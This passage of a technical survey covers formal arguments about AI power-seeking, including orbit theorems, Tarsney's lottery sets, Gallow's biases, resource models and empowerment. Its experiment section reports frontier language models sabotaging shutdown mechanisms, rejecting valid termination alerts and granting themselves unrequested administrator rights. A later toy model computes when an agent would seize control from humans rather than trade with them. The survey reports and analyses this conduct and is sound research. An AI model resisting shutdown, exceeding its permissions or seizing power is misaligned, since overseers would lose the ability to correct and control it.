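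By average reward, survival is better under 1,210 of the 1,680 versions of this reward function, shutdown is better under 321, and the two tie under 149. But the agent maximises only its own reward function, and its decision would be the same if the map had a thousand more rooms that it valued at 0.

Thorstad's working paper distinguishes two readings of the claim about most versions. The claim could be about the agent's own reasoning, but then it is irrelevant, because the distribution the agent uses already includes any uncertainty it has about its reward. It could instead be about the agent's origins, meaning that slightly different designers or training environments could easily have produced one of the other versions. This second reading would be relevant, but the model of Turner and colleagues doesn't include designers or training.

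Thorstad argues that the second reading is often implausible. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that more permutations of the values favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects the same of a superintelligent agent with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning and similarly reasonable training data.

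This objection is the most damaging of the three to any direct inference from the orbit, and answering it requires an assumption like Krakovna and Kramar's random draw. Thorstad's alternative is also an empirical assumption. In CoinRun, training did produce the wrong goal. Thorstad replies that such examples often depend on very simple systems, and that language models show a much better grasp of what people want. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it, so the question depends on how trained systems behave.

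### Turner's reassessment

By 2023 Turner had come to consider his own theorems about optimal policies correct in their narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His main reason was that reward functions are not goals, and he added that real policies are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli had already mentioned the main reason in a footnote. In many methods, reward adjusts the network during training, but this does not ensure that the finished network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations.

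In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) went further and counted both power-seeking papers among "irrelevant counting arguments". The idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward had led him to spend thousands of hours on the theorems, which he regretted.

The memo gives an example that bears on the assumption of a random draw. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so an astronomical number of functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right, but it learned to generalise. Training strongly favours some of the functions that fit its data, and counting those functions does not show which ones it favours.

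The example refutes the general rule that training is equally likely to produce any result compatible with the data. It does not show that the goals training tends to produce are safe, and Turner does not claim this. The memo covers models that learn mainly by predicting text and are then lightly adjusted using human feedback. It explicitly excludes systems trained to be autonomous agents, which are closest to those the theorems describe.

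### Experiments on trained models

Researchers have measured POWER itself only in small environments such as Harris's grids. Experiments on large language models use behavioural definitions instead.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, define power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. They had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, administer a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with at most 25 turns per task. For example, a model asked to create a user with read-only access would be seeking power if it also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights.

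Across four conditions, the researchers varied whether they threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they warned it that they would review its work for shortcuts. Ten runs per model and condition gave 2,800 tasks. Another language model flagged 51 of them as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started on later tasks without being asked, which the researchers partly attribute to hallucination. The threat alone did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the average rate was 1% with only the threat and 2% with neither the threat nor the warning.

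Azarm and colleagues recorded resistance to goal modification separately from these rates. During the runs, they sent a security alert, with a valid code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, often because it doubted that the message was genuine. This resistance is closer to the shutdown choice in the theorems than most of what they counted as power-seeking, but the models' stated reasons were about who had the authority to stop them, not the loss of future options.

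*SysAdmin* does not test POWER. A model that needs administrator rights for its task gains options by acquiring them, so it may seek POWER without breaking the benchmark's rule. Deleting a log to hide its actions would break the rule even if the model gained no options. The researchers also warn that their tasks may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear, and suggest tests that last days or weeks.

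Experiments on shutdown have produced much higher numbers. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some models sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task, in some cases up to 97% of the time, even when their instructions told them not to interfere. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which the rate of resistance varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instruction. Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most authoritative instructions there. According to BlueDot, which organised an attempt to replicate the original result, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous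 instructions explained that result better than self-preservation.

These experiments measure the same outcome that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns, whether an agent lets itself be shut down, but they do not test the theorem's explanation. A high rate of shutdown avoidance in one model on one kind of task shows how that model behaves, whereas the theorem predicts what proportion of the goals that training could have produced would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. A direct test would train many agents on the same task from different random starting points, place each in an unfamiliar situation where it could shut down, and count how many do. Replacing the shutdown state with larger and larger Dreamlands would test the counting argument, which predicts that more agents will enter as harmless states are added.

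## Power as a larger set of attainable lotteries

Most of the theorems so far concern an agent that adds up rewards from one state to the next. Tarsney drops rewards and discounting. His agent moves through a finite decision tree to a final outcome. At some branch points the agent makes a choice, and at others a chance event with known probabilities determines the next branch. The set of outcomes is finite and has at least three members. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises expected utility.

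Each strategy for the tree, including strategies that choose at random, produces one lottery over the outcomes. Let L(t) be the set of lotteries that the agent can bring about from position t. Between two positions, the agent chooses the one whose best lottery has the higher expected utility. Tarsney holds that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and his definitions differ in how they compare two ranges.

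### A randomly chosen goal

To express ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric. Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- It is regular. Every region of non-zero volume in the space of utility functions has a non-zero probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

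A random agent maximises expected utility under such a function and breaks ties with equal probabilities. Symmetry makes all versions of a goal in one orbit equally likely, so a claim about most goals in an orbit becomes a claim about probability. The conditions do not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. Tarsney offers no argument that training gives real systems goals in this way.

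A relation that ranks positions is weakly convergent if the random agent, when choosing between two positions that the relation ranks, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. The relation is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

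### Inclusion and interiority

The simplest definition is inclusion. Position t has at least as much power as position t′ if L(t) contains every lottery in L(t′), and strictly more if L(t) also contains others.

Suppose a position called Drift offers only one lottery, which gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. A second position offers the same lottery and also outcome 1 for certain, so it has strictly more power. If each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, outcome 1 is better than the average of the three in half of all draws, and the agent then strictly prefers the second position. In the other half, the two positions tie. If the agent breaks ties with equal probability, it chooses the second position three times out of four.

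Proposition 1 states that having at least as much power in this sense is weakly convergent, and that having strictly more is strictly but not absolutely convergent. No agent can strictly prefer the smaller set, because its best lottery is also in the larger one. To show that some agents strictly prefer the larger set, the proof takes a lottery that only the larger set contains. The smaller set is convex because the agent can randomise between strategies, so a flat boundary separates it from the extra lottery. That boundary corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above every lottery in the smaller set. The same ranking holds for slightly different utility functions, and by regularity these functions together have positive probability.

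Interiority is a stricter condition, which requires L(t′) to lie in the interior of L(t). The agent at t can then take any lottery in L(t′) and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Let Steer be a position where the agent can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Steer has more power than Drift under this condition, and by Proposition 2 a random agent chooses Steer with probability 1. The proof takes the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is still in the larger set, and every agent that is not indifferent among all the outcomes prefers it.

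An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.6 and 0 expects 0.533 from Drift and 0.65 from Steer. It would therefore choose a gamble on reaching Steer over Drift, even if the gamble carried a risk of up to about 18% of the worst outcome.

### An extra option that changes no choices

Neither definition can compare two positions that lead to different outcomes. Permuted inclusion removes this restriction by relabelling the outcomes. If every lottery in L(t′) is in L(t) after some relabelling, t has at least as much power as t′. This resembles Turner and colleagues' requirement that one set of options contain a copy of another.

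Proposition 3 shows that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy cannot lower the value of its best lottery. But having strictly more power in this sense is not strictly convergent.

In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to a single lottery and going down leads to a choice of two.

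| Branch | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives strictly more power. Outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so it cannot affect the choice. The agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. By symmetry, each preference is equally likely, so the random agent goes down only half the time.

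The second option on the lower branch makes that branch more valuable. With independent uniform utilities, the average attainable value is 0.528 for going down and 0.5 for going up. But the extra option only benefits agents that prefer outcome 2, and they would have gone down without it. As with college and trade school, a higher average attainable value does not imply that more agents will choose that position.

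The lower branch has no interior, because the agent cannot change the probability of outcome 3. Tarsney's fourth definition, permuted interiority, rules out such cases by requiring the relabelled copy to lie in the interior of the larger set. Proposition 4 shows that this relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent, since an agent may still prefer the outcomes available from the less powerful position.

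### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. A numerical measure of power would rank every pair. Tarsney considers one that takes the highest probability the agent can give to an event, meaning any set of outcomes, and averages it over all events. Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking, including the one this measure produces, can be even weakly convergent.

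The proof compares two kinds of control. With the first, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving the rest equally likely. With the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If there are ten outcomes, the first kind leaves nine with probability 1/9 each, while the second gives one outcome a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/12 each.

| Agent's utilities | Value of eliminating | Value of boosting |
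|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 0.917 |
| One outcome at 1, nine at 0 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the position that better protects against it, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the position that offers a better chance of it. Both positions treat all outcomes alike, so relabelling the outcomes doesn't change which position an agent prefers. Agents in the same orbit therefore agree, but different orbits favour different positions. A distribution over agents that meets the three conditions can put almost all its probability near either kind of agent. So whichever position a complete ranking puts first, agents drawn from some such distribution will nearly always choose the other.

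The average over events is 0.583 for boosting and 0.555 for eliminating. If utilities are independent and uniform, boosting is the more common choice. Eliminating is better only when the eight middle outcomes are on average more than five-eighths of the way from the worst to the best, which happens in about 11% of draws. But that prediction depends on the uniform distribution, and not knowing the agent's goals does not justify choosing that distribution. Similarly, POWER ranks all states once someone has chosen a reward distribution.

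Proposition 5 rules out a complete measure of power only for predicting what an agent with unknown goals will do, so such a measure can still be useful for other purposes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for example, proposes axioms for a numerical measure of a person's power across many goals. One axiom implies that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses, and another makes power add up across independent situations.

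### Near-absolute power and long horizons

The gaps in the ranking matter less as an agent approaches what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can attain every possible lottery, so no expected utility maximiser prefers any other position. Near-absolute power gives almost as much expected utility, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries.

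The table extends the Steer example by raising the probability that the agent gets the outcome it chooses. The other two outcomes split the remaining probability equally. The middle column gives the largest risk of the worst outcome that the agent with utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 would accept to leave Drift. The last column gives the probability that an agent whose utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution prefers this level of control to a guarantee of outcome 1.

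| Probability of the chosen outcome | Largest risk accepted | Preferred to a guarantee of outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 65% |
| 1 | 47% | 83% |

More control justifies greater risks. The jump in the last column shows that Tarsney goes slightly too far in claiming that the probability of choosing a position also changes continuously. A third of random agents value outcome 1 most. They keep the guarantee if control is even slightly unreliable, so the probability of choosing control stays below 67%. When control is perfect, they are indifferent, and half of them switch. This fits Tarsney's qualification that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good.

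A growing planning horizon is a different limit, but it sometimes gives the same result. Suppose discounting represents a chance of 1−γ that the process ends at each step, and let the outcome be the state in which it ends. An agent that can reach a room in a hundred steps and stay there can make that room the outcome with probability γ¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.99 at γ = 0.9999. If the agent can reach every state and stay in it, as in Harris's mazes, a long enough horizon gives it near-absolute power over the outcome.

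Being more farsighted does not give an agent more power when the environment is what limits it. From A1 on the eight-state map, the probability of ending at A2 stays below one half at every discount rate, and an agent that has been switched off has only one outcome however farsighted it was. If the outcomes are whole histories, a longer horizon takes a surviving agent further from absolute power, although its advantage over a dead agent keeps growing. In the four-pixel environment, a surviving agent can produce one in 64 of all possible image sequences when T = 2, but only one in about 4 million when T = 10.

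Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to have considerable predictive value for agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power, but relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive options such as a quiet private life. Power in his sense also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any suggested topping, each of them has absolute power over the order. Power is at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not defer.

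### Is power useful by definition?

Propositions 1 and 2 may seem trivial. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) raises this objection to a similar definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and with no downside, it is useful by definition. But an ability to dance the Macarena with no downside is also useful by definition, and that gives us no reason to expect superintelligent machines to dance it. Like Thorstad, Gallow also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue.

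Tarsney replies that the definition Gallow criticises depends on the agent's particular ends, whereas inclusion and interiority do not. His propositions also have consequences for what agents will pursue, since an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

Tarsney adds that the propositions cover more specific goals, namely survival, information and resources. A dead agent has only one attainable lottery, and if a living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps that lottery attainable. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power may expand the set in every direction, although he considers this case more idealised than the other two.

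This reply answers the charge of triviality. The greater weakness, which Tarsney concedes, is that almost every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever hold exactly.

### Outcomes that record the choice

Gallow's own analysis lets an agent care about how it reached a result. He argues that real decisions are "grand world" decisions, in which each possible world includes the act that the agent chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

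This assumption rules out Tarsney's strongest results. If two acts lead to positions with no outcomes in common, neither set of lotteries can include the other, even approximately. Both sets also lack an interior, because each act gives probability zero to every world belonging to the other. Only permuted inclusion can still hold, and it guarantees no more than weak convergence. The argument about survival also fails, since living and doing nothing is no longer the same outcome as dying. Turner found a similar loss when he let goals depend on an agent's actions as well as its observations.

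Tarsney accepts that preferences about the agent's own actions would rule out absolute convergence. He suspects that weak and strict convergence could still hold, because someone who doesn't know the agent's goals has no more reason to expect the agent to be averse to seeking power than to be attracted to it.

Gallow also makes different assumptions about random desires. He assumes that the values of different worlds are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same mean. An agent making a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences is therefore equally likely to prefer either. Gallow identifies three biases that can appear when there are more than two acts.

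The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of act A has standard deviation

σ · √( Σ P_A(W)² ),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. A certain outcome has the full spread σ, and a coin toss between two worlds has 0.71σ, because averaging pulls values towards the middle. Given one certain outcome and two separate coin tosses, the agent chooses the certain outcome 37% of the time and each coin toss 32% of the time. The bias is limited, since Gallow proves that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25% for three acts. He doubts that it favours acquiring technology or intelligence, whose results are hard to predict.

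The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. In his example, an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about the prize, keeping its desires is better when it prefers b and makes no difference when it prefers a, so a random agent that breaks ties evenly keeps them three times out of four. If it also cares whether its desires change, it compares three distinct worlds, two of which require keeping its desires. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

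The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and the agent is equally likely to choose any of the ten complete plans, it waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because nine of the plans begin by waiting. Likewise, a random agent at the fork with nine rooms avoids shutdown nine times out of ten. An agent can therefore have a strong tendency to wait at the first step without favouring any complete plan over another.

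Having more choices does not always make an agent more likely to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 risk of death and, if it survives, choose again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Even if the game stops after two rounds, an agent with normally distributed desires plays the first round about 64% of the time.

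Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Thorstad takes his results to show that arguments from power-seeking need substantive assumptions about what the agents want. Gallow's assumption of independence calls for the same caution, because an agent that values a world with a billion paperclips probably values a world with a billion and one almost as much. If it also cares little about which round of roulette it stopped after, the safe worlds are nearly equal in value, and continuing to play adds little except a risk of death.

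## Power as resources that can be spent anywhere

Tarsney allows that money and computing power may widen an agent's options in every direction, but his decision trees do not show how an agent obtains or spends them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to state Omohundro's informal claim about resources mathematically, and to answer people who expect a powerful AI with no interest in us to leave us alone.

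### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In their model, the world consists of n regions, and region i has a state s_i. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. The region then returns some resources, depending on the action and the region's state. At the next step, the agent can use all the returned resources plus any it kept in reserve.

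A resource can be energy or matter, but it can also be a technology that makes certain actions possible, or a spacecraft the agent needs to affect a distant region. Regions do not influence each other directly. They are connected because the agent can spend resources gained in one region in another.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions, and only the final state counts:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

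The agent faces no discounting or deadline and chooses when to stop, so the time it spends gathering resources does not reduce its utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state.

The theorems depend on a "cheap lunch", the paper's term for a sequence of actions in one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action yields something new. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. The paper's example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which use energy at first and return it later. The formal definition is stricter than this example suggests, because it excludes any investment that temporarily leaves the agent with fewer resources.

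### Regions the agent does not care about

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i. Let u be the highest total it can reach in the other regions without resources from i. By Theorem 2, if a cheap lunch in region i supplies resources that allow a total above u in the other regions, every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i.

The proof compares strategies that take nothing new from region i with a strategy that takes the cheap lunch and uses the resources it gains elsewhere. The first kind can reach at most u in the other regions, plus the constant value of region i. The second gets more than u, plus the same constant, so no strategy of the first kind can be optimal. Theorem 1 gives a weaker result that holds even if the extra resources allow no improvement elsewhere. If a cheap lunch uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle, at least one optimal strategy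 takes something from the region.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about the state of region i. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent assigns to states of that region. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if the resources from region i allow the agent to achieve a total value above u + Δ in the other regions.

### The Bit Universe

In the paper's toy world, each region is a row of m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt. At each step and in each region, the agent can burn one bit, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the agent gives region h a weight of zero, and the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy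 burns all or all but one of the bits in h.

A small example has two regions of four bits each. People live in region h and like its current pattern, 1011. The other region is 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of the zeros in the other region to flip the remaining two, for a total of 2. If it burns everything in h, it can flip all four zeros, for a total of 4.

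Now let each 1 in region h be worth w to the agent.

| Value of w | What the agent leaves in region h | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Nothing but burnt bits | 4 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Two 1s and two burnt bits | 3 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1111 | 1 + 4w |

Here u is 2 and Δ is 4w, so Theorem 3 applies when 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 1/2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the agent still burns part of the region when w is between 1/2 and 1. When w is above 1, the agent invests in the region instead, but the people still lose the pattern they wanted, 1011, because the agent's goal is 1s.

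The last row supports the paper's warning that an agent's interest in a region does not protect the people there. But this result depends on what the agent is allowed to value. The additive utility function allows an agent to value the exact pattern 1011 so highly that it would leave the region untouched.

Tarsney objects that such specific rules for regions and resources limit how well the result supports a thesis about a wide range of situations. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent acts in every region at once, so work in one never delays work in another, and that it stands outside the world it acts on. That separation makes survival and self-improvement awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest treating death as a state of some region that makes all the agent's later actions ineffective, and computing power as a resource that lets it act more often,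 but they call both devices ad hoc.

### A stock that grows

The planning horizon matters most for investment, which the definition of a cheap lunch excludes. The following growth model, which is not from the paper, illustrates this. An agent has a stock of some resource. At each step it can spend any part of the stock for an equal amount of reward, and whatever it keeps grows by a factor g.

A unit spent now gives a reward of 1. A unit kept for one step grows to g units, which are worth γg today, so investing is better exactly when γg > 1. If growth is 5% per step, g is 1.05 and the agent invests when γ is above about 0.952. An agent with γ = 0.9 invests only if growth exceeds about 11% per step. The threshold is about 1% for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

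The table shows what one unit is worth today if the agent lets it grow at 5% and then spends it all.

| γ | Spend after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.003 | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 1.47 | 48 | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.999 | 1.61 | 119 | 5.7 × 10²⁰ |

A small difference in γ determines whether an agent spends everything immediately or saves everything. If an agent that saves has a known final step, it accumulates resources until then and spends them all. Without discounting, a unit spent at the first of 101 steps earns 1, while a unit saved until the last earns about 132.

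### Postponing forever

With no final step, the agent that should invest has no optimal policy. Take any plan that spends something at some point. Keeping that amount for one more step multiplies its discounted value by γg, which is more than 1, so the plan was not the best. The only plan that this change cannot improve is never to spend anything, and that plan earns nothing. (Some plans in this model have infinite discounted value, such as spending 1% of the stock at every step when γ = 0.99. One then has to compare running totals, and the plan with the delay still moves ahead and stays ahead.)

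The trouble can arise even without unlimited growth. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it waits until step k to claim it. The reward increases with k but never reaches 1. An agent that does not discount and lives for m steps should claim the reward at step m, but one that lives forever keeps waiting and gets nothing.

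Discounting restores an optimal policy here for a fixed γ below 1, but not in the limit as γ approaches 1. Waiting until step k+1 is better than claiming at step k only if γ > 1 − 1/k². The agent should therefore claim at step 4 if γ = 0.9, at step 10 or 11 if γ = 0.99 (the two are equally good), and at step 100 or 101 if γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the best step to claim grows without bound, and the optimal policies converge to never claiming. Hutter concludes that we must either fix γ below 1 in advance or refine the criterion, and that it is unclear how to choose γ.

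*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a more familiar version under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and only holidays earn reward. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. An immortal agent works forever. Information can have the same effect as capital. In a problem from *Exploration Unbound* (2024), an agent can either exploit the correct code digits it has found so far or search for the next one. It can always do better by finding more digits before using them, so no policy that stops exploring is optimal.

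### Why a finite MDP always has a best policy

None of this can happen in a finite MDP, where only finitely many policies assign one action to each state and one of them is always optimal. The growth model has infinitely many states, one for each size of stock. Hutter's example also has infinitely many, because the state has to record how long the agent has waited, which has no upper limit.

A modeller has to impose a ceiling on a growing stock to fit it into a finite MDP. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 starts with one unit, and the stock grows 5% per step up to a ceiling of 100. The agent spends nothing until step 94, then keeps the stock at the ceiling and spends only the growth. If the ceiling is 10,000, it spends nothing until step 188. Accumulation always stops in the model, but the modeller's choice of ceiling determines when. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also keep every set in their model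 finite, explicitly to avoid infinite strategy spaces.

Finite models therefore leave out the open-ended incentive to accumulate resources that Turner and colleagues' conjecture about farsighted agents seems to describe. They also avoid the problem that optimal behavior is undefined when every plan has a better one.

### Accumulation in economics

Economists studied the same problems decades earlier and have a well-developed theory of them. In the standard model, a capital stock k produces a net output f(k), which a planner divides between consumption and new capital. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975) traces this model to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. Unlike in the model above, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, and each extra unit of consumption adds less utility. Economists usually measure impatience by a rate ρ, which corresponds to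 γ = 1/(1+ρ).

The optimal path approaches the capital stock at which one more unit adds ρ to output, and then stays there. This is again the condition γg = 1, but g is now the growth factor of the last unit of capital and falls as the stock rises. For example, let f(k) = √k − 0.05k, where 0.05k is depreciation.

| γ | ρ | Long-run stock | Long-run consumption per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.952 | 5% | 25 | 3.75 |
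| 0.990 | 1% | 69 | 4.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 96 | 5.00 |
| limit | 0 | 100 | 5.00 |

More farsighted planners accumulate more, and as Koopmans points out, they consume less at first to do so. But even in the limit, they stop at a finite stock. In this model the stock of 100 is the golden rule, the level that supports the highest consumption forever. According to the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, as stated in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, a path that stays above the golden rule permanently is inefficient, because another path gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some. A planner that kept its stock at 144, for instance, could consume only 4.8 per step. It would do better to consume the surplus of 44 immediately and 5 per step thereafter.

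Whether a farsighted agent accumulates without end depends partly on whether returns diminish, but diminishing returns do not always prevent it. If population grows by 3% a year and the planner weights each generation by its size, an optimal path exists only if the discount rate ρ is at least 3%, which means a discount factor γ of at most about 0.971. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why there is no optimal path without discounting. The planner can save now so that a later generation can run down the capital in a burst of consumption. The later the burst, the more people enjoy it, so postponing it is always better. Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Imposing an end date of a century produces a solution, but one with an arbitrary surge in consumption just before the end.

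What agents do in the middle of a long but finite horizon is the subject of turnpike theory. Its name comes from the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, who compared the best path of capital accumulation to a journey by toll road. Someone with a long way to go should get on to the fast road even if it means a detour at either end, while someone with a short way to go may never use it. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a precise version for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which the turnpike is a fixed best state. At time t of a problem that lasts until T, the distance from the turnpike is at most

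C · D · (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))),

where D adds up how far the starting point and the destination are from the turnpike, and C and ν are positive constants that do not depend on T. With ν = 0.1, the bracket is 0.013 halfway through a problem of length 100 and 0.00009 halfway through one of length 200. A nearly optimal strategy moves to the turnpike, stays there, and leaves it shortly before the end. Only the middle part gets longer as the horizon grows.

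Turnpike theorems are probably the closest established results to instrumental convergence for resources. In the original account, the turnpike is the path of fastest balanced growth, and it is worth joining "no matter where we start, and where we desire to end up". If destinations stand for final goals, planners with different goals behave alike for most of a long horizon and differ only near the end. The analogy is limited because the planners in these theorems share the same technology and running costs and differ only in their endpoints. For nonlinear problems, Trélat and Zuazua establish the exponential bound only locally.

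### When extra resources do not help

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can only add to an agent's freedom of action, so they never do harm. Behind this is the inequality that makes a larger set of lotteries at least as good as a smaller one in Tarsney's framework. If A is the set of available lotteries, B is a set of extra ones and u(l) is the expected utility of lottery l, then

max u(l) over A and B together ≥ max u(l) over A alone.

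The inequality holds for every utility function and every horizon, but only if acquiring the extra resources uses up nothing and nobody behaves differently because the agent has them.

The gain from an extra option is often small, so even a small penalty can outweigh it. At the fork with nine rooms, a tenth room raises the expected reward of the best room from 0.900 to 0.909 and makes no difference to nine agents out of ten. A penalty of 0.01 per step would exceed the average gain.

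Benson-Tilsen and Soares worry about an AI that could strip the Earth, and they consider whether doing so would be worth the resources it used. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. They argue that an agent that can take the energy of both Earth and space will take both, even though space contains far more. To conclude that the Earth would be spared, one would have to show that stripping it uses more resources than it yields. This argument holds for an agent that can work everywhere at once, but an agent with a limited number of machines has to choose where to use them first. It might leave the Earth alone for a time, or it might just as easily strip the Earth first, since the agent would start there.

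Other people's responses are harder to fit into the model, which covers other agents only to the extent that the agent can predict what they will do. The paper's view is that an agent will trade with humans as long as trade brings in more than force. Suppose trade earns the agent 10 per step. Seizing control would earn nothing for 20 steps and 12 per step afterwards, but with probability p the humans defeat the agent and it earns nothing ever again. Seizing control is better when

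12(1 − p)γ²⁰ > 10.

At γ = 0.99, trade is better even if victory is certain. At γ = 0.999, the agent would accept up to about a 15% risk of defeat. As γ approaches 1, the loss from the delay disappears but the risk of permanent defeat remains, so the highest risk worth taking never exceeds one in six.

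## Empowerment: power as control over future observations

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. It requires no rewards or goals, whereas Turner and colleagues' measure of power requires a distribution over reward functions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment* as a general-purpose utility function for animals and robots, which often cannot learn by trial and error because a single error may kill them. Nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as money in the bank does for a person. Othello players similarly learned to judge positions by the number of moves available to them.

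### Control in bits

The definition treats the agent's actions as a signal and its later observations as the message received. If X is the signal and Y what arrives, their mutual information is the average number of bits that Y provides about X:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | x) log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ].

This depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The largest value over all distributions p(x) is the channel capacity, which depends only on the channel. The n-step empowerment of a state is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to its observation n steps later:

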